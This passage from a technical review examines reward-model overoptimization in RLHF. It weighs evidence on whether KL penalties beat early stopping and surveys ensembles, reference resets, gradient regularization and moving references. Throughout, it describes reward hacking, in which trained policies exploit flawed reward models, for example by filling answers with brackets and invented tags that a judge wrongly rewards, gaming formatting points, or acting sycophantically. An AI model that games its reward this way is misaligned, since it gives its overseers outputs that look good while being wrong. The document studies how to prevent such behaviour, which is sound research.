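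The table shows how well four formulas, each with two free coefficients, fit these peaks. R² is the share of variation that a formula explains. The noisy condition used labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of them differed from the exact labels.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
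| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Gold reward clearly grows much more slowly than √M. √log M and log M are harder to tell apart because they are nearly proportional over this range. The difference in fit was not statistically significant with the smallest proxy, but √log M fitted significantly better with the larger proxies and exact labels. Best-of-n and tilting gave nearly identical fits, as the theory suggests.

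These fits describe the height of the peak, not the distance at which it occurs, so they support the advice about the KL limit only indirectly. The gold rewards were also not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely.

The more important limitation is that they did not train any policy with gradient steps. A KL limit of 9 nats that suits best-of-n could stop a PPO run long before its gold reward peaks.

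### Fresh reward models

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. Each round covers d/k and earns (d/k)(a − b · log(d/k)), so the total is

R(d) = d(a − b · log d + b · log k)

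Using k rounds therefore adds b · d · log k to gold reward. With the invented coefficients, four rounds raise gold reward at 55 nats from 1.11 to 2.65.

The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that d adds up across rounds. The second assumption would be roughly true if each round pushed the policy in the same direction. A fresh reward model might push it in another direction, and then the total distance would be less than the sum of the distances from each round.

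The formula cannot hold when the number of rounds, k, is very large, because the gold reward it predicts at a fixed total distance would grow without limit. With many rounds, each round covers only a short distance, where the fitted curve is steepest and least reliable. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round, but do not know what that minimum is.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO with a simulated labeller. Their most successful version pooled the comparisons from all rounds but restarted the policy from the original model each time. Its gold–KL frontier rose with every round, and the gains shrank after the third. Because the policy restarted each round and the reward model had more data each time, this version does not test a log k rule, which also gives shrinking gains.

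Another version continued from the latest policy, but it overoptimized in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth. This doesn't cleanly test the prediction either, because the prediction assumes that each round covers only a small part of the total distance, and these runs had already passed their peak.

The pooled version also illustrates why a limit based on log M would suit PPO poorly. By the fourth round, its reward model had been trained on about 4,000 comparisons, so the data term in the bound would be only 9 nats even with p = 1. But the pooled version's advantage over the others was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

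## Later experiments that vary the penalty or correct the reward

The overlapping gold curves of 2022 came from one proxy size and one main set of training settings, so results from other set-ups matter. A fair test of whether a KL penalty beats early stopping would use several values of β, plot gold reward against KL distance throughout each run, and compare the penalised runs with the best of many checkpoints from the unpenalised run. Researchers who choose β by its gold reward should choose the stopping point the same way. They would also need to repeat the runs with different random seeds, for both the reward model and the policy, to tell a real gap between curves from noise.

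Most later studies varied the KL penalty to show that another method works better, and their designs are less suited to testing whether the penalty behaves like early stopping.

### Ensembles of reward models

The closest replication is *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, in which Coste and colleagues rebuilt the 2022 set-up with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the proxy reward models in the main experiments had 44 million. Human annotators often disagree on a quarter or more of preference comparisons, so Coste and colleagues also made a version of the training data with 25% of the labels wrong.

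They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and combined the five scores in one of three ways. The simplest method takes the mean. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which lowers the reward for responses that the proxies score differently.

The table applies the three rules to invented scores for a sound response, which all five models rate similarly, and for an exploit, which only one of them overrates.

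| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.49 |
| Exploit | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Training on the mean would favour the exploit, while the other two rules would favour the sound response. None of the three rules helps against an exploit that all five models overrate equally.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward, even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, and the final gold reward was significantly lower.

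That 20-fold difference concerns where the runs ended. Coste and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL distance for single reward models at several penalties, but they discuss only the decline and the final score, not whether the curves overlap. Overlapping curves would explain their result if the run with a penalty of 0.2 settled before the peak, because its gold reward would then never decline but also never reach the maximum. A strong penalty that lowered the whole curve could also produce the same final scores.

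For each method, they also picked the penalty with the best final gold reward. For single reward models with noisy labels, the best penalty was 0.01, so runs that overoptimized still ended with a higher gold reward than runs restrained by a penalty of 0.2. They compared scores after 3,000 steps rather than at each run's best checkpoint, so early stopping might have narrowed the gap between single models and ensembles.

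Their distances are also not directly comparable with those from 2022, because they averaged half the square of the log ratio rather than the log ratio itself. Half the square is less noisy and never negative. The two measures agree for policies close to the reference but differ more as the policy moves away. The C-heavy policy from the first three-response example is 0.35 nats from its reference by the usual formula and 0.46 by this one. A response with a log ratio of 10 counts as 50 in the average instead of 10.

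Best-of-n sampling gives cleaner evidence about ensembles because n determines the nominal KL distance from the initial policy. At n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, ensembles improved gold reward over the single-model average by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Since the nominal distance was the same for both, the ensembles raised the gold–KL frontier by changing the reward, which retuning β cannot do in the ideal case.

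The measured disagreement fit the intended mechanism. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO trained on their mean, but only about 20% with the uncertainty-weighted rule. Some errors remained that all the proxies probably missed. When one test prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with the cautious rules repeated themselves less, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city, when it is actually less than 20 miles away.

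### Keeping to text the reward model knows

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to keep the policy away from text that a reward model is likely to score incorrectly. They call a token supported if it could plausibly have appeared at that point in the reward model's training data, and their method depends on whether each token the policy generates is supported.

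To estimate how likely each token is under the comparison data, Dai and colleagues kept the reward model's original next-token output alongside its score and trained both on that data. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is no more than 1 in 10,000. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from each point in a response. Dai and colleagues set the critic's target after an unsupported token to −15, lower than any ordinary value. The critic then tends to rate the token as a bad choice even when the finished response scores well. They prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the policy improves at every update until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

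Reward models do seem to be more reliable on supported responses. In three PPO runs with different seeds, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving fully supported responses. Agreement was 58% to 62% for responses with unsupported tokens, not far above chance, and the share of these responses grew during training.

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to measure the gold reward. Gold reward rose throughout training under the new method with all three proxies. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including ensembles of four reward models.

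Dai and colleagues also plotted their method against PPO with several KL penalties. They report that gold reward kept rising at distances from the reference policy where the penalised runs had already begun to fail, which amounts to a claim that their method improves the frontier itself. A plausible explanation is that a KL penalty discourages movement in every direction, while the reward model may stay reliable far from the reference policy in some directions and only close to it in others. A penalty strong enough for the worst direction would then restrict the policy more than necessary in the rest.

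The comparison provides less evidence about how the penalty relates to early stopping. Dai and colleagues describe the penalised runs as improving near the reference and failing beyond it, as runs on a single shared curve would, but they do not discuss whether those runs differ from one another at the same distance from the reference. They also give no coefficients or number of seeds when they discuss the plot. Their algorithm has its own KL term, so it supplements the penalty more than it replaces it.

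A smaller test included an earlier checkpoint of plain PPO. GPT-4o, used in place of human judges, compared policies after 79 and 158 training steps. Dai and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo ratings, with the starting policy rated 1,178.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| Behavior-supported | 1,225 | 1,254 |

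Stopping PPO at 79 steps would have avoided its decline but gained almost nothing over the starting policy. In a direct comparison, the final behavior-supported policy beat the 79-step PPO checkpoint 60% of the time. An earlier PPO checkpoint might have done better, and the test included no run with only a KL penalty. The result therefore supports the new method but doesn't show whether penalties work better than early stopping.

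Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model. If that model has learned a wrong preference from familiar text, every token in a bad response may be supported.

### A penalty inside the loss

Methods such as DPO train the policy directly on human comparisons, with β as part of the loss. For each comparison, let m be the log ratio log(π(y)/π₀(y)) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues tested three losses:

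DPO: −log σ(βm)

IPO: (βm − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − βm)

IPO pushes m towards 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. SLiC stops increasing m once it reaches 1/β, while DPO keeps increasing it, but more weakly as βm grows. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further, much as it does in PPO. At β = 0, all three losses are constant and the policy learns nothing, so there is no unpenalised run to stop early.

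The β in these losses also controls less than a PPO penalty does. PPO applies its penalty to the responses that the policy writes, whereas these losses depend only on responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible responses and two comparisons that rank the first two in opposite orders. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two responses minimises the DPO loss, but so, whatever the value of β, does a policy that always writes the third response, which nobody has rated.

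In their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, a smaller β led to a larger final KL distance at all three model sizes. As KL distance grew, the win rate against the dataset's summaries generally rose and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a much larger KL distance than the others at the same β and had low win rates. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models had far higher win rates, and the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. IPO also generally kept the policy closer to the reference at the same β.

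Runs of the largest model with a weak KL constraint (small β) reached their best win rates after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL distance increased. Judging these runs by their final win rates, without early stopping, would exaggerate the benefit of a larger β.

Rafailov and colleagues partly allowed for this by plotting four intermediate checkpoints from each run alongside the final policies. The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted their win rates well. It uses only distance from the reference, so it predicts the same win rate for an early checkpoint with a small β and a final policy with a large β if they are equally far from the reference. The fit gives some support to the idea that β mainly sets the distance, but Rafailov and colleagues did not test whether knowing β would improve the predictions. They ran each setting once and judged it on 256 posts, so a win rate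 near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from sampling alone, which would make modest differences between values of β hard to see.

They also added a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training to counter the objective's known bias towards long summaries. This changed the model's curve of win rate against KL distance, but not always for the better. The corrected model did worse than the ordinary one at small distances, and it still overoptimized.

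At every model size, the length of a response explained the most variation in its log ratio when the KL budget was tightest and the policy had moved only a little. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. If models simply learn about length first, an early checkpoint of a weakly constrained run should show the same pattern.

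### Q-learning compared with PPO

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* introduces KLQ, which trains the model to predict the penalised reward still to come after each possible token. KLQ converts those predictions into token probabilities using the tilted-policy formula, so the penalty is built into how the policy computes them. The researchers suspected that KLQ might therefore trade off reward against KL distance differently from PPO.

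They trained 1-billion-parameter policies on summarisation and dialogue with a range of penalty coefficients, then plotted final reward against final KL distance. The two algorithms looked much the same. However, the reward came from a learned reward model, not an independent gold score, so the plot cannot show whether the algorithms differ in true quality or where overoptimization begins.

GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every KL coefficient tested. This might mean that two algorithms can match on proxy reward and still differ in quality. That would be the reverse of the 2022 result, in which proxy rewards differed but gold rewards did not. The evidence from GPT-4o mini is weak, though, because the comparison used only 32 prompts for each task and matched policies by KL coefficient rather than KL distance.

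### Checking the textbook claim

Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, but he cites no experiment for this. The chapter's measured example, the split-data test by Bai and colleagues, compares two reward models during training and does not vary the penalty. The later studies do not supply the missing experiment either.

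| Study | Quality measure | Best checkpoint of an unpenalised run | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Gold reward | Not selected | One PPO seed for each of five single reward models |
| Dai and colleagues | Gold reward | Two checkpoints, in the GPT-4o test only | None reported with the penalty comparison |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 win rate | No unpenalised run possible | One run per setting |
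| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | Learned reward | Not selected | Few |

All four studies varied the penalty, but none reports that a higher penalty gave better quality at the same KL distance. The 2022 experiment tested this directly and found that, at the same distance, a higher penalty gave equal gold reward and a larger gap between proxy and gold reward.

In the 2022 experiments, a higher KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point. After a fixed number of steps, a penalised run may therefore have overoptimized less only because it had not moved as far.

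Lambert also suggests that direct alignment methods let developers work with fixed KL distances. Rafailov and colleagues' results make that look difficult, because the distance reached at a given β depended on model size, the loss function and how much of the training data had been used.

### Allowing for errors in the reward

Two proposals from 2026 try to address the reward model's errors directly. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that keeping a policy near its reference can suppress useful improvement and does not determine what the policy should optimise. They leave out the explicit KL penalty and change the reward signal instead.

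Wang and colleagues suppose that, for each prompt, the true rewards may differ from the proxy rewards by a total of up to δ, divided among the responses in any way. Standard robust optimization chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. They instead choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best possible policy's reward under the same true rewards.

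Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 2, 1.8 and 0, and δ = 1. The table shows the policy each rule selects.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Highest worst-case reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.32 | 0.48 |

Always choosing the first response risks missing a second response whose true reward is 2.8. Standard robust optimization hedges by splitting the probability equally, which makes no use of the first response's higher score. The regret rule also splits the probability but gives more of it to the first response. With δ below 0.2, the rule would choose the first response every time.

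As δ grows, the regret rule approaches equal probability for every possible response, and for a language model most of those would be gibberish. Raising β can always bring a policy back to its reference, but raising δ has no such safe limit in the theory. In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate the correction from responses that the model writes and add it to the reward as a bonus. They still measure KL distance, but use it to adjust δ.

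In their benchmark, gold reward peaked at 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with standard robust optimization. Each peak is the gold reward at that method's best stopping point, so early stopping alone would not have raised GRPO or PPO to the level of the regret method. The peaks do not show which method had more gold reward at a given KL distance.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* concerns the data used to correct a reward before training. In its setting, a language model judges responses cheaply, and developers have a small budget for expert labels. They often spend it on outputs from the starting model, but a sample of typical outputs seldom includes the rare ones that the judge overrates.

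Training with a KL penalty can still find those outputs. In the paper's simplified case, a model can write one good output, with a true reward of 0, or many bad ones, each with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good output 0 and, say, each bad one 1. If the starting model writes a bad output only 0.1% of the time, the judge scores 99.9% of that model's outputs correctly. Yet at β = 0.1, the tilted policy writes a bad output 96% of the time. A larger β would make bad outputs less frequent, but no β would improve on the starting model, because any tilt towards the judge's scores makes bad outputs more common than they were at the start.

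The proposed remedy, envelope sampling, selects outputs by how probable each could become after training on any reward within a set range of the judge's. The developer can do this by training a model against the uncorrected judge, sampling from it, and keeping its rarer outputs more often than its common ones. Experts label the selected outputs, and the developer then corrects the judge and trains the original model again.

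The paper's bounds show how much the choice of outputs to label can matter. Suppose the simplified case has 1,000 bad outputs, and each label corrects the judge's score only for the labelled output. Even after 1.8 million labels on the starting model's outputs, the trained policy has at least a 95% chance of writing a bad output more than 20% of the time. With suitable settings, about 20,000 labels from envelope sampling are enough to correct all 1,000 scores with 95% probability. A real correction, such as revised instructions for the judge, should generalise to similar outputs, so both label counts would probably be much smaller.

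In experiments on writing clinical notes and in a controlled test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with the starting model's outputs left reward hacking in place, while correcting it with envelope samples reduced the hacking. The final training still includes a KL penalty. The theory assumes that this training produces the tilted policy, but in tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO achieved far less reward than the tilted policy at the same distance.

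## Experiments that move the reference model or change the gradient

Developers can also keep the same reward model and change the reference policy or how the optimiser calculates each update. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann and colleagues, tests both approaches. In one experiment, moving the reference gave more gold reward at the same KL distance than any fixed penalty the researchers tried. Other results suggest that a KL penalty does more than early stopping.

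### Resetting the reference

With reference resets, a copy of the current policy becomes the new reference every R steps, so the penalty drops to zero and starts growing again. Ackermann and colleagues took the method from work on reasoning models, where researchers feared that the penalty would outweigh the reward and so reset the reference when reward stopped rising. Ackermann and colleagues instead used a fixed schedule, usually with R = 200.

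In the ideal case, resets achieve nothing that a smaller β would not. If each round converges before the next reset, it tilts the previous round's policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(k · r/β)

A single run with coefficient β/k would converge to the same final policy. (Gao and colleagues did predict a benefit from training in k rounds, but they assumed a fresh reward model for each.)

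Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarising Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model supplying the preference labels. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model twice, once with β = 0.06 and no resets, and once with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, roughly as the formula predicts. (Five resets make six rounds, so the formula's exact match for β = 0.3 would be β = 0.05.) The run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward.

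They also plotted gold reward against KL distance for this model, and resets did better than every fixed β. The fixed β values they list range from 0.03 to 0.08, with no unpenalised run. If an unpenalised run would have followed the same curve as the penalised ones, as in 2022, then resets also beat early stopping here, but the experiment did not test whether it would.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summary to the one in the dataset, with the best β for each method.

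| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model raised win rates substantially for three of the four models, and the smaller Pythia model with resets outperformed the larger one without them. The larger Qwen model did not improve. It already had the highest win rate with a fixed reference, so there may have been less overoptimization to prevent. In DPO, by contrast, resets changed each model's win rate by less than 2 percentage points.

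Resets loosen the constraint as training goes on, so Ackermann and colleagues tested loosening by itself. They kept the starting model as the reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives the same series of ideal policies as resets. This did better than a constant β but not as well as resets. With 1,500 steps in total, longer rounds (larger R) generally gave more gold reward for a given KL distance, although R = 400 took too much compute for regular use.

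### Why resets might help

One possible reason is the penalty's gradient. The derivation assumes that training follows the gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀), but Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the usual penalty in GRPO, the algorithm Ackermann and colleagues used, has the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π). The best policy under that penalty multiplies each reference probability by β/(c − r), where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This factor grows much faster than an exponential as r approaches c. Two rounds multiply two such factors, and in general no single β gives the same result.

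In the earlier four-response example, a single run with this reversed penalty has a mean gold reward of −0.29 at 0.595 nats, while the tilted policy has 0.44 at the same distance. The gap is large partly because the example's one bad response is where the reversed penalty does the most harm. Many rounds with a large β would approach the tilted policy, so resets would raise gold reward at that distance. Ackermann and colleagues do not discuss this explanation and say only that they used their training software's standard estimate of the penalty.

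Their own explanation concerns the shape of the reward. They argue that a policy exploiting a reward model has often climbed a narrow peak, where a small change in its parameters would lower the proxy reward sharply. On a broad, flat peak the reward model is more likely to be right. The argument has three steps:

1. Training that penalises steep gradients tends to end on flat peaks.
2. At a flat peak, the policy seldom produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
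3. If similar responses have similar true rewards, every such pair is a mistake by the reward model, so fewer of them means a more accurate reward model.

For the last step, they prove a lower bound on the reward model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts preferences between pairs of the policy's own responses. Call two responses close if the distance between them is at most δ, and assume that the true rewards of close responses differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the proportion of pairs that are close but have proxy rewards more than K apart, with K greater than Lδ. Then

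loss(proxy) − loss(true reward) ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

If 10% of pairs have true rewards within 0.5 of each other but proxy rewards more than 2 apart, the excess loss is at least 0.013. This is small compared with the 0.69 loss of a reward model that guesses, so the bound is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

The second step assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy adds normally distributed noise of a fixed size to an average response. A language model instead chooses among discrete texts, which have no obvious distance between them. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but they acknowledge that one formatting mistake can make a right answer wrong.

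The argument also covers only abrupt errors. If a reward model gives slightly too much credit for each extra sentence, its error grows gradually with length, and this kind of length bias is common. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that favouring flat regions could even encourage reward hacking if the reward model is wrong in some of them, though they did not observe this.

Their measurements fit the account. In a run with resets, they tracked the gradient norm, which measures how steeply reward changes with the parameters. It jumped after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. Sharpness, the largest drop in reward among 32 small random changes to the parameters, fell with it, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. But all three could fall together because training was converging in each round, so a direct test has to change the gradient norm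 itself.

### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularization does this by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the training objective. The exact gradient of that extra term requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it by comparing two ordinary gradients:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser calculates the gradient g₁ of the loss, where a lower loss means a higher reward.
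2. The optimiser temporarily moves the parameters by ε · g₁, with ε = 0.001. This takes the policy slightly downhill in reward.
3. It calculates a second gradient, g₂, at the new point from the same responses.
4. It restores the original parameters and updates them using g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the regularization.

When the slope is constant, g₁ and g₂ are equal and the correction is zero. The correction is large where the slope changes quickly, and it steers the policy towards regions with a gentler slope. Computing the second gradient adds little to the total time because generating text is much slower. In one experiment on mathematics problems, generating each batch took 7.4 seconds, while the second gradient increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

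Stronger regularization lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's responses, sometimes below its starting level, which neither resets nor an ordinary KL penalty achieved. The loss can also fall because the policy produces pairs of responses that are easier to tell apart, but this drop is better evidence for the account than the measurements during resets.

Results with a gold model are less encouraging for gradient regularization. In small, single-seed tests of design choices on the summarisation task, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a win rate of at most 58.4% with gradient regularization. The same model reached 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. The runs may have differed in training length or tuning, but they don't show that gradient regularization raises the gold–KL frontier, and the evidence in its favour comes from other tasks.

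### A challenge to early stopping

One of those tasks was AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the final policies against reference answers. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early and tuned the coefficient for each kind of regularization.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
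| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The best unpenalised checkpoint was worse than the penalised run at every model size, by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 percentage points. If penalised and unpenalised runs followed the same curve, it would have been at least as good. The smallest model gained nothing without regularization, though the penalised run shows that it could improve by training on the same reward model.

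The weight this result deserves depends on how the researchers chose the checkpoints. They used the win rate during training but do not specify what judged it. If GPT-4.1 nano did, the stopping rule was very well suited to the final scores, which the same model judged, and the failure of the unpenalised runs is hard to dismiss. If the reward model did, the estimated win rate would have kept rising during overoptimization, and the rule would have stopped the unpenalised runs too late.

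Checkpoint spacing also matters, because an unpenalised policy can move very fast. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model without a penalty and ended the run after about 1,000 steps because its KL had already reached 200 nats. Such a run could pass its peak between two checkpoints, while a penalised run would stay near its own peak for much longer. The penalty would then have the practical advantage of making a good stopping point easier to hit, but it would not have raised the frontier.

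Tuning also favoured the penalty. At the two smaller sizes, Ackermann and colleagues tried five values of β and kept the best, whereas a run without regularization has no coefficient to tune. If five runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. This matters less for the 3-billion-parameter model, where the gap was largest and they tried only two values of β.

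For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated the whole process twice more, with new starting policies and reward models. Win rates with the KL penalty were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, so the choice of starting policy and reward model mattered more than the choice of method. Gradient regularization beat the penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, while resets beat it once and lost twice. The seed-by-seed results do not include unregularized runs, so the comparison with unregularized training, which matters most for early stopping, has no similar check.

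"No penalty" also meant something different in 2022. Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs still had PPO's clip, whereas Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the clip had no effect. Their unpenalised runs were therefore less constrained than Gao's, and a KL penalty may contribute more when nothing else limits the policy's movement.

Taken together, the results are the best evidence yet that a KL penalty can beat early stopping, although the doubts about checkpoint selection remain.

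### When the reward is a rule

How much a penalty helps also depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using two kinds of reward. In one, a rule compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. Both rewards also included points for formatting. The table shows true accuracy after training.

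| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. This is expected if a penalty mainly slows the policy down, because when the reward is nearly right, a policy that has moved less has also learned less. The researchers did not tune β for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have reduced the score less.

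When Ackermann and colleagues used a model as the judge, the larger policy collapsed without regularization. In the smaller policy's unregularized run, answers filled up with brackets and invented tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. The judge's scores rose steeply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the gradient norm began to grow at about the same time.

The table gives accuracy only at the end of training, so the large gap between 55.5% and 1.9% is weak evidence about early stopping. Keeping the starting model would have given 37.5% accuracy, and an early checkpoint might have scored much higher.

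Even the scoring rule allowed mild reward hacking. It gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for good formatting, and without regularization the smaller model optimized formatting at the expense of accuracy. Gradient regularization produced more correct answers and slightly worse formatting.

### References that follow the policy

Resets move the reference model in jumps, but it can also move continuously, as an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters. At each step, the new average is η times the old average plus 1 − η times the policy's current parameters, so the reference lags behind the policy.

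Zhang and Ba's equations show how this changes training when the gradient varies slowly. Take a direction in which the gradient is g, and let h measure how quickly KL divergence grows in that direction. With learning rate α, the gap between the policy and its moving reference settles at a constant size, and from then on the policy moves at each step by

α · g · (1 − η) / (1 − η + αβh)

With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the policy eventually stops changing. With a moving reference, the policy keeps changing, but more slowly in directions where KL divergence grows quickly. If αβh is much larger than 1 − η, the step is proportional to g/h, which is a natural gradient step. A moving reference should therefore bring an ordinary optimiser closer to the ideal path, where every policy has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL distance. The equations do not include gold reward.

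WARP's results match this prediction for proxy reward. Ramé and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 7B model with a moving reference and compared it with several fixed penalties. Overall, the moving reference gave more reward at a given KL distance. A fixed penalty of 0.01 gave similar reward at small distances, but the reward then levelled off.

The full WARP method adds two steps. It trains several policies separately and merges their parameters, then averages the merged model with the starting model. Varying the weight in this average gives models at different KL distances, and at the same distance, these models had higher reward than the checkpoints saved during training. Averaging a finished policy back towards its starting point was therefore better than stopping early, as measured by the reward model.

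But those plots show the same reward that the policies were trained on. Ramé and colleagues used their largest reward model for training, so they had no larger one to use as a gold model, and they caution that their reward model is accurate only at small KL distances. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, runs with a KL penalty also had higher proxy reward than runs without one at the same KL distance, but their gold reward was no higher.

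Preference comparisons give some independent support. On a scale where 0 means a tie, the policy with only a moving reference scored 0.07 against Mixtral, a strong open model at the time. WARP scored 0.13 after one iteration, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. The merging and averaging steps therefore seem to have improved quality. However, the compared models were at different KL distances, so these scores do not show a higher gold–KL frontier either.

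Zhang and Ba used a moving reference for tasks with checkable answers. Together with a more precise estimate of the KL penalty, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. Accuracy is a good measure of true quality here, but the scores were not compared at equal KL distance, and the result does not separate the effects of the two changes.

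*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that periodically replaces the policy with the moving average, then resets the average to the starting model. The policy loses some reward at each reset but recovers quickly, and the researchers hoped it would regain the useful changes without the damage. They designed the method partly in response to the 2022 finding that a KL penalty seemed only to slow training.

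Their clearest test used two translation models in a chain, one from French to English and the other from English to German. Training rewarded only the German, so the English could deteriorate unnoticed. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | German (rewarded) | English (not rewarded) |
|---|---|---|
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
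| No penalty | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all the improvement in German and lost none of the English. Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted the best English score at each level of German throughout training, and Elastic Reset had the higher English score at every level it reached. The comparison includes earlier checkpoints of the unpenalised run, so stopping that run early would not have matched Elastic Reset. The plot has no KL axis, so it does not test gold reward at equal KL, but the English score measures a kind of quality that the reward ignored.

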